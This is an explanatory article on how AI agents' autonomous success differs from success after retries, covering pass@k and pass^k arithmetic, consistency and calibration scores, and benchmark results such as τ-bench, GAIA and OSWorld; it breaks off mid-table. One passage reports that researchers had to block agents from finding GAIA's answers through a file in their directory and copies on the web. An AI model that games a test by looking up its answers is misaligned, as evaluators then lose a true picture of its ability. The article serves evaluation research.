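# Reliable autonomous problem-solving and success after repeated prompted retries: how AI systems differ on the two, and how to test it

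## What is the difference between solving a problem alone and solving it after retries?

An AI agent is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) together with software that lets it search files, run code and change things on a computer. People give agents tasks that would take a skilled person minutes, hours or days. Some reported successes took one instruction and no further human input, while others came only after a person had rejected several wrong answers, perhaps explaining the mistake, and asked again each time.

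The difference matters for claims of general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task including new ones, because improvised methods can reach right answers as long as strict testing filters out the wrong ones. The mathematician Terence Tao would rather call this combination "general cleverness", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label*. The difference also matters for decisions about unattended use, because a person who reviews an agent's output can catch mistakes that would otherwise go through. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore hold reviewed tools to a lower standard of reliability than unattended ones in *New Paper*.

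### One bug, four repairs

Suppose a company bills its subscribers monthly, and some got no invoice in February. A programmer gives an agent the code and asks it to find and fix the bug. The bug is in a date function. For a customer who joined on 31 January, the function adds one month, gets 31 February, which does not exist, and rolls over to 3 March. The agent's first fix misses this and changes how the program handles time zones.

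The attempt can then go four ways. In the first, called self-repair, the agent runs the program before submitting, using an invented customer who joined on 31 January. The February invoice is still missing, so the agent undoes its change, traces the dates, repairs the function, runs the program again and submits.

In an automatic rerun, the agent instead submits the time-zone change as finished work. A script then runs a test the programmer wrote beforehand, which checks for that customer's February invoice. The test fails, so the script discards the work and restarts the agent from scratch. The fourth submission passes.

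Or there is no test, and the programmer checks each result herself and replies only "wrong, try again". If the third submission is right after two of these replies, it counts as success after bare rejection.

Or she tells the system that the time zones are fine and the problem is how the date function handles 31 January. After this correction, its next submission is right.

All four stories end with the same repaired function, and someone who sees only the function cannot tell which of them took place.

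### The terms

An attempt, or run, is one complete try at a task, from the instruction to the submitted result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that develops the Claude models, calls it a trial. A retry is a further attempt at the same task after a failed one, whoever or whatever starts it, and a prompted retry is one that happens because a person asked for it. The bare rejections produced three attempts, two of them prompted retries, and the correction produced two attempts, one of them a prompted retry. Self-repair strictly counts as one attempt and no retries because the agent submitted only once, although in everyday speech it tried twice.

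The checker is whatever decides whether an attempt has succeeded. It can be a test suite, a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a formal proof), another model, the agent itself or a person. A good checker judges the result rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent's last message says that a flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Checkers can also pass a bad solution or reject a good one. The programmer's test would pass a repair that fixed only the 31 January case and left a customer who joined on 31 March without an April invoice. A model in Anthropic's guide failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better solution.

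The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks and automatic retries. Anthropic treats the model and scaffold together as the agent under test, so the number of attempts depends on whether the rerun script is part of the scaffold. If it is, the agent made one attempt, during which the model failed three times and then succeeded. If the script belongs to whoever is running the test, the agent made four attempts. Either count is defensible, but a claim of success "on the first attempt" means little unless readers know what counts as part of the agent.

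An intervention is any human input after the task is handed over, including rejections, corrections, hints and restarts. The programmer's test is not an intervention because she wrote it before the handover, though it does bring in some of her knowledge of what a right answer would look like. In a correction, the person says what is wrong or what to do instead, not only that the answer is wrong.

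The related term self-correction can be misread, because a model can revise its own answer after someone or something else finds the mistake. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use the term for any process in which a language model revises its own answers while in use, whether the feedback comes from the model, a tool such as a code executor, the known right answer or a person. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses a narrower term, intrinsic self-correction, for revision without external or human feedback. The agent that ran the billing program would not meet that standard, because the program's output was external feedback, but it still worked alone in the sense that matters here, because no person took part. An automatic rerun that starts afresh is not self-correction under Kamoi and colleagues' definition,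 because the model does not revise its earlier answer.

### Four questions to ask of a reported success

The invoice bug suggests what to ask when someone announces that an AI system has solved a hard problem.

The stories differ in who noticed the failure. In the self-repair story, the agent noticed it itself and never submitted the wrong repair. In the other three, it submitted the time-zone change as finished. Without the test and the programmer to catch the mistake, the same customers would miss their invoices again next February.

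When there are several attempts at a problem, either the system or a person has to choose the successful one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes a strategy called best-of-n, in which a model generates several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. The article compares this to several students who work separately and then hand in only the best paper. It may be unfair to compare such a model with one student, but the system does make the choice itself. When a person chooses, she contributes the judgement of which answer is right, even if she offers no advice. For example, a programmer who types "wrong" after each of the first two answers and stops after the third has chosen the third.

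Retries differ in how much information the person supplies, which can range from nothing, through a bare "wrong", to the location of the fault or the repair itself. Some interventions carry no information about the solution, such as typing a password or restarting a crashed machine. Others supply something that belonged in the original instruction. If the programmer had forgotten to mention that the missing invoices were February's, telling the agent later would correct her request more than its answer. Kamoi and colleagues apply a similar rule to experiments, classing a set-up as unfair if it holds back information that could have improved the first answer until the correction stage.

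What an agent keeps from a solved problem depends on its memory and what its developer does, whichever kind of retry led to the original success. Suppose that a month later the company's reminder letters go astray for the same reason. A human colleague would probably check the date function first. An agent may start from nothing, find a note that its scaffold saved, or run on a model that its developer has since trained on such cases.

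| How the repair came about | Who noticed the failure | Who chose the successful attempt | What the person supplied after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | The agent | The agent | Nothing |
| Automatic rerun | The test | The test | Nothing |
| Bare rejection | The programmer | The programmer | That the answer was wrong |
| Correction | The programmer | The programmer | Where the fault lay |

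Real cases rarely fit one row. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives a fairly open account of the work. Experts gave feedback on some of the proofs, and staff then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. Staff also arranged a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. For some problems, they presented whichever of a few attempts they judged best. OpenAI at first believed that its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but came to believe it was incorrect after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

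Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. This is relevant to the third and fourth questions, because staff seem to have carried some information from one attempt to the next. The model was also still in training, so later attempts came from a changed model. OpenAI called the process "not as clean as we would like". The account doesn't show how many of the proofs the model would have produced from the problem statements alone, though this doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

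### Why retrying is not a sign of dependence

The number of tries a system needs may be a fair measure of its speed or cost, but it doesn't measure how much the system depends on others, because a system can fail and then repair its own work without outside help. Programmers do this all day when they run their code, see it break and change it, and nobody concludes that they needed help.

The literature on agents treats persistence in the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the observer level, the most autonomous, an agent that meets an obstacle keeps iterating until it solves the problem or finds a way round it, and the user can only watch or, in an emergency, switch it off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,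 2026) counts it in an agent's favour if it responds to a tool error, such as a timed-out request, by retrying or falling back on another method. So the useful test is whether the failure would have remained if nobody outside had stepped in. An agent that catches its own mistake before it submits is working alone, however many drafts it discards.

An AI system works autonomously when it goes from instruction to submitted result without human intervention. If an agent stops to ask whether the missing invoice should be dated 28 February, the programmer's answer is an intervention, even though asking was sensible. A reviewing model that rejects bad drafts is not intervening in this sense, because no human is involved, although Feng and colleagues would allow another AI system to fill the role of user. They also define autonomy as the extent to which developers intend an agent to operate without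 its user, which suits people who are building agents. The record of what happened is a better guide to whether a reported success was autonomous, because a person can still help an agent that was meant to run by itself.

A high level of autonomy doesn't show that a system is capable either. As Feng and colleagues point out, developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades scientific systems from 0 to 5, likewise cautions that its levels describe degrees of human intervention and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit.

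### How autonomy and reliability come apart

Reliability means succeeding every time on tasks of a given kind, despite small changes in wording or conditions, and signalling when success is unlikely. This definition draws on Rabanser and colleagues, who looked at how the aviation, nuclear power and car industries use the word and found four recurring parts. Consistency is getting the same outcome when the same task runs again. Robustness is maintaining performance when the instruction is reworded or a tool malfunctions. Predictability is expressing confidence that matches actual performance, and safety is keeping the damage small when something goes wrong. They score safety separately because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

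On one measure of consistency, an agent that fails a task on every run gets the same score as one that always succeeds, because both do the same thing each time. That is reasonable if the aim is to separate reliability from ability, but a company that uses an agent to send invoices needs it to succeed as well as be consistent.

Autonomy and reliability can occur separately. An agent that works through a list of bugs overnight without human help is fully autonomous, even if half of its fixes are wrong. Another agent may propose each change to a programmer, who rejects the bad ones, and their billing software may run for a year without producing a faulty invoice. The agent and the programmer achieved that reliability together, so we can't tell from the record how the agent would perform alone.

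Reliability and autonomy can conflict. An agent that flags a repair as doubtful is more reliable, in the sense of signalling likely failure, than one that submits the same repair with confidence. But if the programmer reads the warning and replies with advice, the attempt is no longer autonomous. An agent that never asks for help remains fully autonomous even when it submits faulty repairs.

The second round of First Proof nearly guaranteed that the systems worked autonomously, but it did not measure how reliably they could solve the same problem. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours, with no limit on the amount of text it could generate and no further interaction after the start. It could retry internally as often as time allowed, but nobody could tell it that a proof was wrong.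 Their comparison of the two rounds lists the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first and "near-guaranteed" in the second. They made no such guarantee for an informal round with other problems, which was open to anyone, and asked participants for a complete transcript showing the human involvement. In the formal round, each system submitted at most one solution per problem, so repeated runs would be needed to show whether a system that solved a problem once would solve it again.

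## What do success rates show when a system may try many times?

If an agent repairs the invoice bug once, we know only that it can. If the programmer runs it twenty times from the same starting point and twelve runs succeed, she can estimate its chance of success on a single attempt at about 60%. Whether that is good enough depends on what she needs. One success among several attempts is enough if she has a test that catches bad repairs, but every attempt has to succeed if the agent must do the same job every month with nobody checking its work.

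Researchers use three measures of success. pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which gives:

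- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.6 and two attempts, pass@2 is 84% and pass^2 is 36%. Unless p is 0 or 1, more attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

Someone who reruns the task until it succeeds will need 1/p attempts on average, counting the successful one. That is 1.7 attempts at p = 0.6 and ten at p = 0.1. The number needed can vary widely. At p = 0.1, the first ten attempts all fail 35% of the time.

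It is hard to estimate p, the chance that a system solves a problem on a single attempt, from one success. The chance that the first success comes on exactly the third attempt is (1 − p)² × p, which is 9.6% at p = 0.6 and 8.1% at p = 0.1. So knowing that a system succeeded on its third try barely helps us tell whether it usually solves the problem or usually fails, even if nobody helped it between attempts.

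### Where the measures came from

pass@k comes from code generation, where a test suite can sort working programs from broken ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues saw drawing many samples and keeping one that passes as an approximation to the way programmers try approaches and fix bugs. It is a rough one, since a programmer learns from the failed version and a fresh sample doesn't.

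They also found that the best temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of the 100 samples has to be right. A developer who quotes the best figure for each measure may therefore be describing two differently configured systems.

pass^k came three years later, from customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents handle requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, with a language model playing the customer. The checker compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and also looked for any information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues thought pass@k suited tasks with good verification, such as coding, and wanted something stricter for work where consistency matters.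 GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Estimating them from a set of runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so an evaluator runs the task n times and counts c successes. The standard estimators consider every possible group of k runs among those n and work out what share of the groups contains at least one success, or nothing but successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that n runs allow:

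- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose three of five runs succeed and k is 2. The five runs make ten pairs. One pair has no successes, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Three pairs have two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10, or 0.3.

Putting the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the earlier formulas gives biased estimates of 0.84 for pass@k and 0.36 for pass^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average. It is equivalent to drawing runs from the pool with replacement, so the same failed run can count twice. It overestimates pass^k on average because the same success can also count twice. The bias is an average over many sets of runs, and a single set can still give exactly the right values, as this one would if p were 0.6.

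*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, uses the standard estimator for pass@k but the shortcut for pass^k. It runs each task twenty times, which keeps the shortcut's error small when k is small. At p = 0.6, the true value of pass^2 is 0.36, and the shortcut's estimate averages 0.37 with twenty runs and 0.41 with five.

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers often report only pass@1, too often from a single run of each task, and rarely say how many runs they used.

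### Two systems with the same pass@1

Imagine a benchmark of ten tasks. System A always solves six of them and never solves the other four. System B has a 60% chance of solving each of the ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |

Extra attempts don't change A's results. B has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4^5) of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 7.8% chance (0.6^5) of succeeding all five times.

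If the ten tasks are bugs and the company has a sound test for each, B is the better choice. With five attempts at each bug, B will probably fix all ten, while A will never fix more than six.

Now suppose that the tasks are monthly billing jobs that nobody checks. After five months, A will have done six of its ten jobs correctly every time, while B will, on average, have done so for fewer than one. Rabanser and colleagues consider A's pattern far more manageable. Once the company has found the four jobs that A gets wrong, it can give them to someone else, but B has no fixed set of failing jobs to reassign.

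One run per task can't distinguish the two systems, and adding more tasks of the same kinds doesn't help, because about 60% of the runs will succeed either way. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that with n runs per task, even an unlimited supply of tasks does not in general determine pass@k for any k larger than n. Anyone who projects from ten runs to a thousand has to assume something about how task difficulty varies.

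*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a curve that shows this variation directly. The curve, Cover@τ, gives the share of tasks that a system solves with probability at least τ. A's curve stays at 60% for every threshold above zero. B's stays at 100% up to a threshold of 0.6 and then drops to zero. The area under each curve is 0.6, which is the pass@1 of both systems.

### Scoring consistency by itself

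Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². System A scores 1, because p is either 0 or 1 on every task. System B scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

The score is easier to grasp as agreement between pairs of runs. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to consistency in general. Two runs of B on the same task both succeed 36% of the time and both fail 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time, slightly more often than two tosses of a fair coin. Outcome consistency is twice the chance of agreement, minus one, which gives B a score of 0.04.

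The score also rewards consistent failure, so an agent's score falls from 0.64 to 0 when its chance of solving each task rises from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5. On GAIA, a benchmark of web research and reasoning tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them so regularly.

pass^k doesn't have this problem, since an agent that always fails scores zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, contains real examples of both kinds of consistency. On one class of tasks, eleven of thirteen agents never got a task right three times out of three, and their failures recurred from attempt to attempt. On another class, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass@3 and pass^3. It must therefore have got each of those tasks right all three times or wrong all three times, as system A would.

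The number of runs also affects the outcome consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the observed success rate in place of p. B's score would then average about 0.23 instead of 0.04, because the success rate over five runs is often further from one half than p is. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

### Why tasks need separate calculations

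The formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply to one task at a time. For a benchmark score, an evaluator has to calculate the value for each task and then average the results. Averaging p first and then applying the formulas would give system A the same scores as system B, including a pass@5 of 99% that A can never reach.

The same error occurs in milder form whenever some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two tasks have success chances of 0.9 and 0.3. Calculated separately for each task and then averaged, pass@2 is 75% and pass^2 is 45%. Using the average chance of 0.6 instead gives 84% and 36%, which overstates pass@2 and understates pass^2. It overstates the benefit of second attempts because many of them go to a task the system has already solved. It understates repeated success because that success is concentrated in the easy task. Using the average also gives a misleading expected number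 of attempts. For A, 1/0.6 gives 1.7 attempts per task, but A needs one attempt for six of the tasks and would never solve the other four.

*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use in software products, shows how large the gap can be. The model Kimi K3 succeeded on 73.8% of attempts over three runs per task. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@3 would have been about 98% and its pass^3 about 40%. The measured figures were 87.6% and 58.8%. It solved 59% of the tasks in all three runs, failed 12% in all three and had mixed results on the other 29%. GPT-4o's result on τ-bench looks similar. A uniform 61% chance of success would have given a pass^8 of 2%, but the measured figure was 25%.

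The few real systems examined here fall roughly midway between A and B. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) divides the variance of p across tasks by the largest variance possible for the same average, which gives 1 for system A and 0 for system B. For two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, the result was between 0.41 and 0.61. Kimi K3's three figures on E-Bench imply about 0.5. Systems in this range have some tasks they can't do, some they nearly always do, and a sizeable group on which another attempt may well help.

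Uneven difficulty also explains why the gains from retrying tail off. On any single problem that a model can solve, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average failure rate over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hardest ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving half the tasks and a 1% chance of solving the other half. After ten attempts at each, about 45% of the tasks remain unsolved, whereas only 5% would if every task had the average chance. After a hundred attempts, 18% remain.

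*Beyond Pass@k* points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the system has any chance of solving. Reaching a high score can then require very little ability. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in sixteen guesses. Random guessing almost never produces a correct open-ended proof or program, so even one success in a thousand attempts is informative there.

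A high pass@k can also overstate how well a system copes with change. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that, on a benchmark where nothing changes between runs, pass@k equals the expected score of a program that stores one successful sequence of actions and replays it blindly. A developer who sees a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k may train the model to do regularly what it now does occasionally, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k does not predict performance after such training or set an upper limit on it.

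### When one failure makes the next more likely

Even on a single task, attempts may not be independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs can share a prompt template or the state of a cache (temporarily stored data). If such a condition varies between batches of attempts, successes and failures cluster. This makes pass@k lower and pass^k higher than the formulas for independent attempts would give.

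Suppose the billing agent needs a customer database that works on three days out of four. The agent succeeds 80% of the time when the database is working and always fails when it isn't, so its overall success rate is still 60%. If it makes five attempts on the same day, pass@5 is 75% rather than 99%, because retrying doesn't help on a day when the database is down. pass^5 is 25% rather than 7.8%. If the agent instead makes one attempt on each of five separate days, and the outages are independent, pass@5 is again 99% and pass^5 is 7.8%. An agent that retries immediately may therefore gain much less than one that waits.

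How common this is seems to depend on the kind of work. Bay and Yearick studied a small Llama model that had answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After they adjusted for each problem's difficulty, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. That supports the independence formulas for fresh answers to a fixed question, but it doesn't test agents that depend on databases and other outside services.

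Adding a second agent doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model worked in series on 6,000 missions. One failed on 39.4% of them and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Because they worked in series, a mistake by one may have caused some of the other's failures, and some missions were presumably harder than others. Pairing models from different vendors weakened the association but didn't remove it. These results are a reason to doubt that a second copy of a model will catch what the first one missed, though the experiment didn't test retries by a single agent.

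Prompted retries usually break the independence assumption in a more direct way. In a continuing conversation, the system can see its failed answer and whatever the person wrote about it. The chance of success by the kth attempt is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ),

where each p after the first is the chance that the attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Say the first attempt has a 60% chance. If a good correction raises the second to 90%, the chance of success within two attempts is 96%. If the system clings to its first idea and the second attempt has only a 20% chance, the figure is 68%. Two fresh attempts would give 84%. Knowing pass@1 is not enough to tell which of these applies.

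### What the numbers don't record

pass@k counts a task as solved if a right answer turns up anywhere among the attempts. Something still has to find it. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result of letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of k samples. They also tried doing without the oracle. A version of Codex with extra training on short, self-contained functions produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems in a hundred samples. When they instead submitted the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, only 44.5% passed. For about a third of the problems, then, a correct program was there and this rule passed it over.

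The count of attempts would be the same whether a test script or the programmer had rejected the failures. pass^k and outcome consistency don't record this difference either, because they use only the final verdict on each attempt, not whether the agent knew it had failed.

The success count also doesn't show whether the agent had help. Suppose the programmer explains the date function after the second failure and the third attempt succeeds. The count is still one success in three, the same as if one of three fresh runs had succeeded without her help, but it no longer estimates what the agent can do alone.

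## How reliable are current agents when nobody helps?

To learn what an agent can do alone, researchers have to run it several times on the same tasks without helping it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most accurate agent succeeded about 80% of the time, but its stated confidence barely indicated which attempts had succeeded.

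### Fifteen models under changing conditions

Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, the web research and reasoning benchmark, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran every model on every task five times. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so that random sampling would not add to the variation.

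The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, and had tools return the same data in different formats. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores over both benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
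|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Share of accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

An outcome consistency of 0.85 over five runs means that two random runs of the same task have different results about 9% of the time. At 0.55, they differ 28% of the time. An agent that fails consistently can also score high. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, almost the same as one that succeeds on 79% of its attempts.

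An early draft of the study gave a much lower range for consistency, 30% to 75%. Those figures were the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, because the formula gave no credit for partial agreement. Before the final version, the researchers corrected the formula and blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through a file in the agent's directory and copies on the web.

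Rewording instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than making their tools fail. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but the worst agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when instructions were reworded, such as from "cancel my subscription" to something like "end my plan". This matters for unattended work because customers phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some of the faults and format changes an agent would meet in practice.

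Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A score of 0.80 means that the two differ by 20 percentage points on average. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is the chance that a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a failed one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

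An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but a programmer who can check only a few of its repairs can't use the reported confidence to choose which ones. The most accurate agent in the study comes fairly close to this.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

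Some of this flatness comes from how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and the robustness measure compares an agent only with its own normal accuracy. An agent that fails five tasks in six therefore still scores 0.69, which leaves little room for better agents to score much higher. The separate measures are more informative, and they show that discrimination in particular is poor.

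The researchers list other limits. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold might produce a different profile. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Running models at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings.

### Would a capable enough agent need a separate test?

Rabanser and colleagues think developers need to consider reliability separately from accuracy, because current models are far from perfect and agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as systems A and B did. They accept that accuracy would be enough for an agent that never fails, since it would always be consistent and could state full confidence every time. For unattended work where mistakes have serious consequences, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%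 before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for this.

Their own results give the objection some support. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, but the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest discrimination score.

Part of their reply also seems weak. They expect accuracy to stay well short of perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. But a company's invoices don't get harder to process every year, and an agent might eventually process them so well that nobody needs to study how it fails. The reply is more convincing for agents that keep getting harder work.

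Rabanser and colleagues think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They therefore don't expect progress to follow a straight line through their draft results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate the causes of inconsistency. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

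To test whether chance explained the inconsistency, the researchers removed the randomness from three smaller models' outputs and ran each task three times. The share of tasks that succeeded all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still failed some tasks that they had solved on another run. Small differences on the screen can also make an agent fail. When the researchers made cosmetic changes irrelevant to the task, the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 showed a smaller drop that could be noise, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed.

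Ambiguous instructions mattered more. An instruction may have two sensible readings while the checker accepts only one, so an agent that picks a new reading on each run will pass some runs and fail others. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to specify what the checker required, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They took the missing details from the benchmark's own scoring scripts, so some of the original failures were due more to the benchmark than to the agents.

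Asking a necessary question doesn't make an agent unreliable. If the programmer hasn't said which date the missing invoices should carry, an agent that guesses may be right on one run and wrong on the next, while one that asks can be right both times. Asking makes the agent somewhat less autonomous, but it also alerts her that the instruction was incomplete. But if the agent asks about something it could have looked up, it hands back work she had delegated.

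Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested help after a failure, with a language model playing the user and up to five retries. GPT-5 solved 55.7% of the tasks three times out of three when the simulated user reported only that the attempt had failed, and 63.2% when the user explained the mismatch. With the explanation, Kimi's rate rose from 49.6% to 63.4%. For GPT-5 and Claude, though, one attempt at a clear instruction worked about as well as, or better than, several attempts at an unclear one when the user reported only failure.

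The researchers last tested whether changes in strategy between runs made agents unreliable. An agent may edit a spreadsheet through its menus on one run and write a script on the next, and one method may be more likely to fail. Giving the agent a fixed plan in advance did not consistently help. The researchers then drew up plans from earlier runs, knowing which had succeeded, and refined them once. With these plans, the share of clarified tasks solved on every run rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plans and recovered to 66.2% with the refined ones.

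These effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the tests of randomness used weaker models than the other tests. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that unreliability comes mostly from unlucky sampling, which developers could remove by changing a setting.

### How small risks add up

The airline requests in τ-bench are short, and an agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. Suppose a task takes 70 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.99^70, or about 49%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get each step right 99.986% of the time, which allows about one mistake in 7,000 steps.

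This is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its own work. If it catches and fixes nine of every ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 70 steps rises to 93%. Routinely running the billing program before submitting may therefore help more than making each step slightly better.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the same reasoning into a model of agents' success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the person's time. Success then declines with length in the way that radioactive material decays. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing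 a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. So an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time should complete 3.2-hour tasks 80% of the time. For 99% success, tasks would have to be about h/70 long, or just under nine minutes for this agent.

### Does the constant rate fit?

Ord's model is meant to explain data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) recorded how long people took on a range of tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. They found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three.

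Later models don't fit Ord's model any better. On METR's original set of tasks, its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Under Ord's model, the 80% figure would have been 93 minutes. *tdko's shortform* quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
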